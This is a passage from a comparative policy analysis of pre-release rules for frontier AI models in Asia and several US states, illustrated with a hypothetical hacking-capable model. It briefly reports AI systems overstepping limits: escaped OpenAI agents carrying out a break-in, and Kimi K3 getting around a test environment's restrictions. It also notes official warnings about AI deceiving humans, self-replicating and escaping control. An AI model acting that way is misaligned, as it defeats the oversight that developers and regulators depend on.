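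A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if its revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won, if its AI services earned at least 10 billion won, or if it averages more than a million Korean users a day. For a company with revenue of 1 trillion won, the maximum fine is 0.003% of annual revenue. A fine this small gives a large developer little reason to comply, so it would do so only to protect its reputation and its relations with the government.

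For now there is little enforcement. In December 2025 the ministry refused to suspend the duties but promised to suspend fines temporarily, according to Yoo (2025), *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. The grace period lasts at least a year from January 2026. During that time, officials will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. Covered developers therefore already owe the duties, but the ministry is unlikely to pursue a missing risk assessment unless someone has been harmed.

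In February 2025, nearly a year before the AI Basic Act took effect, South Korea's data protection authority announced a temporary suspension of new downloads of the Chinese app DeepSeek. It acted under a different law, over possible privacy breaches rather than the model's capabilities.

### Vietnam: assessment before use

Vietnam's National Assembly passed its Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, and the law took effect on 1 March 2026. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system could significantly harm life, health, lawful rights, the public interest or national security. A system is medium-risk if it could confuse or manipulate people who don't realise that they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content, and all other systems are low-risk.

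In Vietnam, the provider classifies its own system before putting it into use, and can ask the Ministry of Science and Technology for guidance if the classification is unclear. It must notify the ministry if it classifies the system as medium-risk or high-risk. The criteria include the system's effect on rights, safety and security, the field of use, and the number of people it could affect.

A high-risk system also needs a conformity assessment before it goes into use, and another after a significant change. The law requires the prime minister to issue a list marking which high-risk systems must be certified. A registered or recognised outside body must assess those systems. For other high-risk systems, the provider may do the assessment itself or hire such a body.

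The outside certificate limits release, and South Korea's statute has no similar requirement. How much the certificate limits release depends on which systems are on the list. A short list would leave most high-risk providers to assess themselves, while a long one would delay ordinary products unless there were enough qualified assessors.

The law has no separate class for powerful general-purpose models and no compute threshold. Such models may still count as high risk, because the law defines high risk by possible harm, broadly enough to include a system that can attack computer networks. But the criteria fit a finished product better than a model on its own. A hospital's diagnostic tool has a known field of use and an approximate number of patients, so its maker can assess it on both. The developer of a general-purpose model would have to guess how it will be used, and could reasonably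 argue that the companies building on the model should do the classifying.

If a released system causes a serious incident, Vietnamese authorities can also require its suspension, withdrawal or reassessment. Systems already in operation on 1 March 2026 have twelve months to comply, or eighteen in health, education and finance.

### Japan: guidance without penalties

Japan's parliament passed its AI promotion law on 28 May 2025, and it has been fully in force since 1 September 2025. Most of the law is about government policy. It created an AI Strategy Headquarters under the prime minister and requires a national plan for AI research and use.

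The law gives companies one general responsibility, to try to use AI to improve their business and to cooperate with government measures. It also requires the government to draw up guidelines in line with international norms, and to study cases in which improper development or use of AI has harmed people's rights. After such a study, officials can give companies guidance and advice, but the law sets no fine for ignoring it.

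Under Japan's other laws, including those on privacy, copyright and medical devices, a company can still face penalties for what its AI does, but the promotion law adds no check before release. The argument for this approach is that guidance is quick to change and avoids writing into law a technical measure that may soon be out of date, a concern South Korea's study group is already dealing with. The approach works only as long as developers choose to cooperate, and a foreign developer with little business in Japan has less reason to do so.

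### Heron under the three laws

Suppose Alder trains Heron with the 3 × 10^25 FLOP it budgeted, and finds in May that the model can break into well-defended networks. Alder still plans to sell access from 1 July.

Heron's training compute is well over the EU's threshold but below South Korea's 10^26 FLOP, so Article 32 does not apply. Alder must still tell Korean users that the service runs on generative AI and label its output. If Alder had used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, Heron would probably meet all three conditions, and Alder would have to send the ministry its risk assessment and a description of its safeguards. It could still launch on 1 July without waiting for a reply.

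In Vietnam, Alder has to classify the service before launch, regardless of the amount of computing. A chatbot that people could mistake for a human is at least medium-risk, so Alder must notify the ministry. The hacking ability is a strong argument for classifying the service as high-risk. If Alder accepts that class, Heron needs a conformity assessment before 1 July, and an outside body must certify it before launch if the prime minister's list requires certification for that kind of system. If Alder classifies the service as medium-risk, it can launch after notifying the ministry, and it would be up to officials to challenge the classification.

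In Japan, Alder can launch on 1 July without filing anything under the promotion law. If customers then use Heron to break into Japanese companies, the government can investigate and advise Alder to restrict access.

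## China: security assessment and filing before public launch

China comes closer to pre-release approval than the EU, South Korea, Vietnam or Japan. Before a company offers a chatbot or image generator to the public in mainland China, it must assess the service's security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice the CAC can withhold acceptance until it is satisfied with the service. The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023 and which took effect on 15 August that year. AGORA (2023) provides an English translation.

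### Who has to file

The Interim Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They exclude companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, such as a laboratory with an unreleased model or a bank with an assistant for its own staff. Offering a model through an API counts as providing a service, so the rules apply even if the developer doesn't provide a chat interface.

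Article 17 of the Measures requires a security assessment and a filing only for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase comes from older rules for websites. The 2018 regulations, translated in *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (Creemers, 2018), apply it to forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos, live streaming and any other service that gives people a channel for expressing opinions or could incite the public to particular activities. Regulators read the phrase broadly, although a chatbot that answers one person in private fits it awkwardly. According to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), the duty in practice covers all public-facing AI services, including APIs open to users and services developed abroad.

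It is less clear whether the rules cover business use. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, drew on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. It cites some industry insiders who reported that regulators had applied the rules to products meant only for business customers.

The duty to file depends on whether a service is offered to the public, not on the model's training compute or capability. A small Chinese firm that builds a homework helper on its own weak model and opens it to the public has to file, while a Chinese laboratory that builds a model with Heron's hacking ability and uses it only internally does not. For a foreign service that breaks the rules, the Measures provide for "technical measures", which in practice would mean blocking access from the mainland.

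### A registration that works like an approval

The written rules make the duty look milder than it is. Article 17 refers companies to the filing procedure in the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which posts or products a user sees. Those rules let a company file up to ten working days after starting the service. The 2018 regulations require a security assessment report before a new service goes online, but they call for officials to review the report on paper, with inspections where necessary.

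Scholars have disagreed about whether registration amounts to licensing. Bit Wise quotes the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported that lawyers had observed many firms only registering their assessments, without needing a licence. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, concluded that regulators had turned registration into something closer to licensing by refusing to accept registrations until they were satisfied with a model's safety.

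The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan for public-facing products. They describe two parallel filings. The older algorithm filing is largely a formality. In the newer "large model" filing, which covers public generative AI, regulators test the model before launch and can keep it offline. One lawyer told Bit Wise, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." Pi and colleagues also classify the system as pre-market approval, although they note that the local testing has no explicit legal basis. A company that disagrees with the testers therefore has little written law to cite.

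### A filing, step by step

The procedure has changed often and varies between provinces, but its main steps are these:

1. The company makes the ordinary algorithm filing through the CAC's website. It identifies itself, the algorithm and the product, and completes a self-assessment on an official template.
2. For the large-model filing, it assesses the service against a national standard, or pays an outside assessor to do so. It sends the local CAC office the report, the user agreement, its rules for the people who label training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
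3. It gives the provincial office test accounts. Officials try out the model and, if its behaviour does not satisfy them, the company adjusts it and they test again. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced this testing to other agencies.
4. The central CAC receives the file. Accounts differ on whether provincial offices reach their own view first or only forward the documents.
5. The CAC issues a filing number and publishes the service in its next list. The company must display the model's name and number, and report changes to the filed information within ten working days.

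An app that simply calls a model already on the register needs only a lighter registration with the local office.

Under the Measures, authorities can order a company to correct a breach and, in serious cases, to suspend the service. Pi and colleagues also list forced takedowns, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal liability for the people responsible. Some app stores also refuse new apps without a registration number, so the rule takes effect even without official monitoring.

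The CAC publishes successful filings in batches, with only basic details such as the company and product names. It does not release the assessments, the results of its own tests or the names of companies still trying to pass.

### The questions and the pass marks

The standard for the self-assessment, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes it as a recommended standard, but Pi and colleagues say it serves as the benchmark for large-model filings. Its drafters included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, universities and state bodies.

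The translation in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting terrorism, and spreading pornography or harmful falsehoods. Nine concern discrimination. The other fourteen cover commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, violations of individual rights such as privacy, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. The developer has to write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 and update them monthly. It then runs these checks:

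| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

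The last check stops a developer from passing the assessment with a model that refuses to discuss any sensitive topic. Its questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history, "heroic martyrs", gender and health.

The 90% mark is an average over all the risks, which makes it a poor test for rare but very serious failures. An average is a reasonable measure for offensive remarks, since no chatbot avoids them entirely, but one usable recipe for a biological weapon could cause a disaster. Suppose a developer's 2,000 questions include 50 on promoting terrorism, the minimum for that risk. A model that gives an unacceptable answer to all 50 and handles every other question well would fail at most 50 of the 1,000 sampled and pass with at least 95%, though the regulator's own testers might notice the problem.

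The standard has no separate heading for cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. A model that gave instructions for a weapon would probably violate the items on endangering national security or on other illegal content, but the standard does not require the developer to measure how much a model could actually help an attacker. The insiders Bit Wise interviewed all expected content to be central to the regulators' tests too. Zou and Zhang likewise say the Interim Measures are aimed particularly at the safety and security of information content.

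### How many services have passed

The number of filings has grown quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* lists 302 services by the end of 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 a year later. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives a total of 1,245 by 31 October 2026, with another 955 apps and functions on the lighter register. New filings averaged about 37 a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026.

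These totals count services, so they are a poor guide to how many different frontier models the CAC has examined, and they don't include a pass rate. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust its model and try again.

Bit Wise gives no typical waiting time, saying only that some companies may spend a long time in the cycle of testing and adjustment. One lawyer said in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the volume of filings and was considering reserving the full procedure for high-risk models. That August, the agency's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to "optimize the filing process" and lower companies' costs.

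A developer does not seem to need a separate filing for each new model version. Pi and colleagues found only two entries for DeepSeek as of November 2025, the first published seven months before the company's famous launch in January 2025, although DeepSeek released several models over that period. Under the national standard, developers should repeat their in-house assessment after an important upgrade. If regulators rely on that assessment alone, a company could file a modest model and later replace it with a far more capable one that only its own staff have assessed.

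### Severe risks in Chinese rules and guidance

An earlier version of the standard, AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), told developers to be alert to the risk that AI might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, or be used to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or pass mark for any of these. The 2025 standard is much more detailed on training data and assessment methods but omits the passage on catastrophic dangers.

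Such risks have since become more prominent in official guidance. The CAC oversaw a safety governance framework in September 2024 which acknowledged that future AI might acquire outside resources, replicate itself and compete with humans for control. A second version, in September 2025, warned of a sudden leap in intelligence and added a principle of "preventing loss of control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The government issued version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Companies do not need to show that their models meet the frameworks' principles before filing.

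The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has more legal weight but is vague. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes the amendments as requiring ethics standards, risk monitoring and safety assessments. The passage of Article 20 quoted in *Boiling the Frog* (2026) directs the state to "strengthen risk monitoring and assessment and security regulation". This gives ministries a basis for making rules on severe risks, but does not itself set specific requirements for developers.

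The rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, are more concrete. In May 2026 the CAC and two other bodies issued guidelines telling developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk and say that users should keep the final decision. For lower-risk uses such as office work, they rely mainly on self-assessment and industry self-regulation. *Boiling the Frog* also describes a mandatory standard that would set minimum requirements for agents, but the standard was unfinished when the paper appeared in May. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a comparison of national regimes published in October, still gives China a 0 for its reach over agents and the top score of 3 for outputs.

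Testing is developing more slowly than the guidance. In July 2026 the authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, attributes this to concerns about data leaks and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). The government has also been drafting emergency response guidelines for generative AI services, and updated the draft in September 2025.

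### Drafts of a general AI law

China has no general AI statute. One has been in the State Council's legislative plan since 2023, but according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* it had not passed as of October 2026. In August, a senior foreign ministry official said China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation.

Scholars' drafts have explored stricter duties for the most capable models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, lists a draft AI law for China among the texts that tie extra scrutiny to training compute. A later government bill may drop the compute trigger, but adopting it would change China's current approach, which requires assessment and filing only when a model is launched to the public.

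### Fast development and catastrophic risk

Supporters of approval before launch can cite China as evidence that such a requirement does not stop an industry from growing. More than a thousand services have passed, and Chinese laboratories have kept producing strong models. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models, used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in by escaped OpenAI agents after more restricted US models proved less useful. Some local governments also reward filing. Shenzhen, for example, offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

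This is decent evidence that a check before launch need not be ruinous, but weaker evidence about how much it holds companies back, because nobody knows how many products they delayed or abandoned. Bit Wise suggests that some firms may turn to business customers, or launch abroad first while they wait. Developers can also reach users without a public service in China, for example by releasing open-weight models that people use abroad. A content test is also fairly easy to run, since a developer can put a few thousand questions to a chatbot and filter the bad answers. Finding out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen takes specialists and possibly laboratory work, so we can learn little from China's record about how long companies would wait for an approval that depended on such tests.

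The opposing view is that the filing system is mainly a tool of censorship and has little bearing on catastrophic risk. The standard's list of 31 risks and the exemption for internal use support this view. In August 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around a test environment's restrictions at the British government's AI Security Institute. The Chinese standard does not require developers to test for this ability.

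Still, the CAC already has routine access to models before launch and the practical power to keep them offline, which regulators elsewhere lack. Sheehan (Carnegie Endowment, 2023) called the algorithm register "regulatory scaffolding" because officials can reuse it for new requirements. They have since extended it from recommendation algorithms to generative AI, and the September and October 2026 filings included a service that imitates human companionship or personality. The CAC could add a test for hacking or biological weapons in the same way, without waiting for a general AI law.

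The regulator's staff might not be able to judge the results of a new test. Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify even the present submissions, and a provincial office good at spotting forbidden political content may have nobody who can assess a cyberattack. Filing would also still be required only for public services, so the test would not address internal use or the theft of a model during development.

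## California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts: from a ban on risky releases to disclosure and audits

No American state can test a frontier model before its launch and block its release, as Chinese officials can with public chatbots, although California's legislature voted in 2024 to forbid the riskiest releases. Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, so the country's first such laws come from the states, and Congress could still pre-empt them. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

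### SB 1047 and its veto

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, passed both houses in August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a computing cost of over $100 million. It also covered fine-tuned versions of these models if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have set the compute thresholds.

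The main rule barred developers from offering a covered model to customers or the public if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The rule also barred developers from using such a model themselves for anything beyond training and evaluation, such as writing software in-house.

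Before training, the developer would have had to write a safety protocol, secure the weights and make sure it could shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep records of the tests and take reasonable care over safeguards. From 2026, it would also have needed a third-party auditor to check its compliance every year.

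The developer, not an official, would have judged the risk before launch, and the attorney general could have sued for a court order or a fine. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $10 million. The word "unreasonable" was the weak point, because a developer would have had to predict how a court would judge a risk that nobody could measure well.

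Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that it set stringent standards by model size without adequately considering whether a system operated in a high-risk environment. R Street Institute's *California’s AI contradiction*, a critique from a free-market think tank, quotes his complaint about applying "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". Newsom also warned in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

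Heron is a good example of what worried Newsom. SB 1047 would not have covered it, despite its hacking ability, because its training compute was less than a third of the bill's threshold. This is a reason to add a second test for smaller models, but it does little to justify having no rule for the largest ones. The argument about high-risk environments is even weaker, because a general-purpose model has no single intended use.

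### SB 53: publish a framework and follow it

On the day of the veto, the Office of the Governor of California (2024) announced that Newsom had asked leading experts to help develop "workable guardrails", starting from an empirical analysis of frontier models and their risks. Bommasani and colleagues published the resulting report in June 2025 and recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

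SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Newsom had rejected the same kind of threshold before. It is easier to defend in SB 53 because the developer of a harmless large model that is wrongly covered now has to produce some documents rather than face a lawsuit over the release. The threshold can still miss a dangerous smaller model, and Heron is as far outside SB 53 as it was outside SB 1047.

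The heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates. The main duties are these:

1. A large developer publishes a safety framework and complies with it. The framework explains how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased weights and how it handles internal use.
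2. At or before the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model, the developer publishes a transparency report. Every frontier developer gives basic facts such as the intended uses. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a large developer also has to disclose its risk assessments and how far third-party evaluators took part in them.
3. The developer reports critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. ObjectSecurity, a security vendor, notes that the deadline falls to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and that the report then goes to whichever authority is appropriate.
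4. A large developer sends the same office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

The law also protects whistleblowers and lets members of the public report incidents (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). Each year, the state's technology department recommends to the legislature how to update the law.

Under SB 53, a limited release can count as deployment. A developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If Heron were big enough to be covered, Alder would have to report if it gave the model to a bank's security team to look for flaws in the bank's own software, but not if it lent the model to a firm it had hired to test it.

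A model does not have to reach any set level of safety before release. The closest requirement is that a developer follow its own framework. If Alder commits in its framework to certain safeguards before selling any model able to attack a power grid, selling one without them is unlawful. But Alder wrote the framework and can change it. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days after a material change to publish the new text and a justification, so Alder could loosen its framework on 20 June, launch the model on 1 July and publish the change and its reasons on 20 July. It could not lawfully lie about any of this, since the law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

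The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and trivial for the leading developers. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that tech industry lobbying weakened the bill's provisions on safety and liability.

### New York drops its prohibition

New York's legislature had passed a stricter text three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Under the June 2025 version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The act defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage. An early draft also required annual third-party audits, but the legislature dropped that requirement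 before the vote.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. In 2026 they passed the amendments, which replaced most of the original text with provisions close to California's.

| | Bill of June 2025 | Law from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No such rule |
| Companies with the main duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Those with revenue over $500 million |
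| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The deleted sentence mattered most for a developer that properly documents a dangerous model. Suppose a company's own tests show that a model gives serious help to people who want to make a biological weapon. The company reports this accurately, finds that its framework allows the release, and releases the model. The attorney general could have argued that this release was illegal under the June 2025 text, but the company has probably complied with the final law.

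New York kept its faster deadline for reporting incidents, three days compared with California's fifteen. The difference matters if somebody has stolen a model's weights, because copies can spread in the extra twelve days. Large developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Registration identifies the developers to the state but does not require anyone to examine their models.

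### Illinois: auditing the developer

Both of these laws rely on the attorney general to notice when a company breaks its own rules. Illinois addressed that problem in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires large frontier developers to have an independent third party audit them every year from 2028. The legislature passed the bill in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July.

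The other duties follow California's pattern. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on the bill, lists a published framework with annual updates, a transparency report before a new or modified frontier model is deployed, and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments. The framework must cover risk assessment, mitigations, cybersecurity and internal governance.

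The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act and the framework in each area the framework covers. The Act also regulates the auditor's access to material, how long the developer must keep the results, and what the developer must publish.

Suppose a version of Heron is large enough for the Act to cover. Under Alder's framework, its security team will have the model try to break into 20 practice networks, and an executive must refuse the launch if it succeeds on more than five. An auditor can confirm that the team ran all 20 trials, that Heron broke into four networks, and that the executive then signed the form. This check is valuable because a company under commercial pressure might be tempted to run only 12 trials. But if the practice networks were much harder to enter than a real power company's, Alder learned very little from the test. It could still get a clean audit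 because it followed its framework.

A clean audit is not an approval of Heron, and Alder would mislead people by advertising it as one. The company can launch a model without waiting for the auditor, and it does not have to withdraw a model after a bad audit.

Developers accepted this fairly readily. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in support, according to Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, and OpenAI presented the bill as a step towards a national standard for the most capable models. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a non-profit that lobbies for such laws, testified that three leading companies had reported in their own evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. His evidence came from the developers' disclosures, which somewhat supports the idea that disclosure can lead to stronger laws.

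### California certifies the auditors

Anybody can call themselves an AI auditor. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws to change that, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026.

SB 813 creates an official status for independent verification organisations (IVOs). The statute, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules and criteria. Applicants submit their qualifications and their proposed benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free of control by the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from those companies at market rates if the payment does not depend on the result. Each IVO reports to the agency and the legislature every year, and the agency can suspend or end its status,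 for instance over misrepresentations or lapses in cybersecurity.

The law expressly states that no company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or deploy AI in California. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. The benefit of an audit to a developer comes in court. If somebody sues Alder over harm that Heron caused, the fact that Alder had an audit in line with a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

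AB 1405 makes registration compulsory for AI auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case to the attorney general. Like the Illinois audit, a covered audit concerns compliance. It assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An IVO may also have the skill to test a model, but neither law requires a developer to allow such testing.

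The legislature softened AB 1405 through amendments. Earlier drafts would have started registration in 2027 and barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. That was a sensible precaution, because the companies most likely to hire auditors are also their clients. The final text bars auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. It also bans audits by anyone whose financial, business or other ties would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

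Amendments of 24 August cut even more from SB 813, removing a planned AI standards and safety commission and the state's task of writing minimum and advanced safety standards. BSA (2026), the software association that also objected to South Korea's draft notice, welcomed the changes. California will now certify those who check AI models, though it has not written a standard for a safe model. Working groups are supposed to identify suitable standards, and their members must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts.

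BSA still opposed the bill. It argued that California was creating a class of official auditors before deciding which uses of AI need an audit, and that the bill set no minimum requirements for an IVO's experience, accreditation or validated methods. It also feared that companies would buy audits defensively, because a court may hear about them. This is likely, though supporters of the law would probably consider it a success. The complaint about qualifications is the strongest, since customers and juries will trust an official auditor even if it is not competent. The agency could address this by setting demanding criteria. OpenAI belongs to BSA but, as Xinhua reports, supported both measures.

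Nine days after signing, Newsom issued executive order N-9-26 to speed up both laws. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), the order also asked agencies for recommendations by 16 November on mandatory independent verification, auditors who work inside the developers, kill switches and wider incident reporting. The order may explain why Moses gives 1 May 2027 as the due date for the IVO criteria, eight months before the statute's deadline.

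Virginia is also considering a licence for auditors. A 2026 law, HB 797, directed a legislative commission to study the idea and recommend a bill. It is unclear whether enough people can do this work, and News From The States (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, describes lawmakers as still learning what the job involves.

### Massachusetts: testing the models themselves

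The Massachusetts Senate has passed a provision that would require regular testing of frontier models by outsiders, which none of the other state texts would do. The provision is not law. It is part of a long economic development bill, and the House passed its version without any rules on frontier AI.

The Massachusetts Legislature's base text resembles SB 53, with the same thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue. It requires a framework and a report at or before deployment, and sets fines of up to $1 million and then $3 million. On 23 July 2026 the Senate took up amendment 471, which went much further. The amendment's text, in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would require a large developer to publish a risk report at least every 180 days, covering its released models and any model in internal use whose capabilities materially exceed theirs. Two separate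 outside checks would follow.

| | Compliance audit | Model evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| How often | Every year | At least every 120 days |
| Main question | Has the developer followed its framework and met its reporting duties? | What catastrophic risks do its models pose? |
| Access | Unredacted documents and other necessary material | The same, plus the developer's most capable frontier models |
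| Publication | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Redacted report within 30 days |

The audit is similar to Illinois's. The auditor would report whether the developer had substantially complied, explain any material deviation and assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

The evaluation deals with the problem of Alder's unrealistic practice networks. An evaluator would independently assess each type of catastrophic risk, taking account of the model's capabilities and the developer's safeguards, and would assess how far the models can automate AI research. It would also review the developer's risk report and say publicly whether it disagreed with the conclusions or thought the company had blacked out too much. The evaluator could not depend on the developer financially, apart from a market-rate fee that did not vary with the result, and would have to certify its independence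 to the attorney general.

The Massachusetts evaluation schedule does not depend on when a model is released. If evaluators finish their work in May and the developer first runs a new model in June, the public could be using it for a couple of months before the next evaluation. But evaluators would often get access before release. A developer that uses its best model internally for four months before launch, as some do, would have to give outsiders access to it during that time. The rule could therefore act as a pre-release check on the companies that wait longest to launch, but not on those that release quickly.

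An evaluator's finding that a model is dangerous would not in itself block the launch or lead to a fine. Developers can be fined for missing or false documents, unreported incidents and breaches of their own frameworks. However, a company that ignored a published warning would be in a weak position if someone later sued it.

The provision will die with its bill if the House and Senate don't reach a deal by 5 January 2027, when the session ends. According to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, the House passed its bill by 148 votes to 2 on 8 July, and the Senate replaced the text with its own on 24 July. On 30 July each chamber appointed three negotiators to a conference committee, including Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions. Formal votes on conference bills used to end in July, but Healy (2026), in *July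 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*, explains that new rules allow them later. The committee had still not agreed by 3 December, when one of its House members said that lawmakers might not finish all 12 bills in conference, while one of its senators was optimistic.

Either the House negotiators have to accept the AI text or the Senate has to drop it, and companies have lobbied on both sides. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagrees with the other big developers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* quotes an Anthropic lobbyist saying the Senate version "raises the bar on AI safety" while letting innovation continue. Two safety groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, also back the Senate version.

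OpenAI wrote to the committee in August that Massachusetts should copy Illinois, and later said it wanted the federal government to handle independent assessments (Drecksler, *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations*). *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) describes the Massachusetts proposal as an attempt to set the strictest state safeguards in the country. A company that already faces an annual audit in Illinois can fairly complain if a second state requires one under slightly different rules. That complaint is less convincing against the model evaluations, because no other state requires them.

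Drecksler also reports Google's objection that no testing standards exist yet, so neither the results nor compliance would be certain. The amendment's timetable supports this objection. Evaluations would start on 1 January 2027 for companies that had qualified as large developers for 180 days, but the attorney general would have a year from the Act's effective date to produce a plan for evaluators, including standards for their qualifications. The first few rounds would therefore take place without those standards. One could answer that evaluators have to publish their methods, and that standards tend to develop from flawed early attempts. That answer is reasonable as long as the results only inform the public, but it would be much less reasonable if a failed evaluation could stop a release.

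### How SB 53 is working

Of these laws, only SB 53 has a record, and it is short. Thirteen writers, led by Scott Singer, published an assessment for the Carnegie Endowment in November 2026. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call the law "a critical first step" that should not be the last, and they see its purpose as producing evidence. Legislating too early may lock in rules that do not work, and waiting may leave the public exposed, so SB 53 makes companies disclose what they know while the state learns enough to write better rules.

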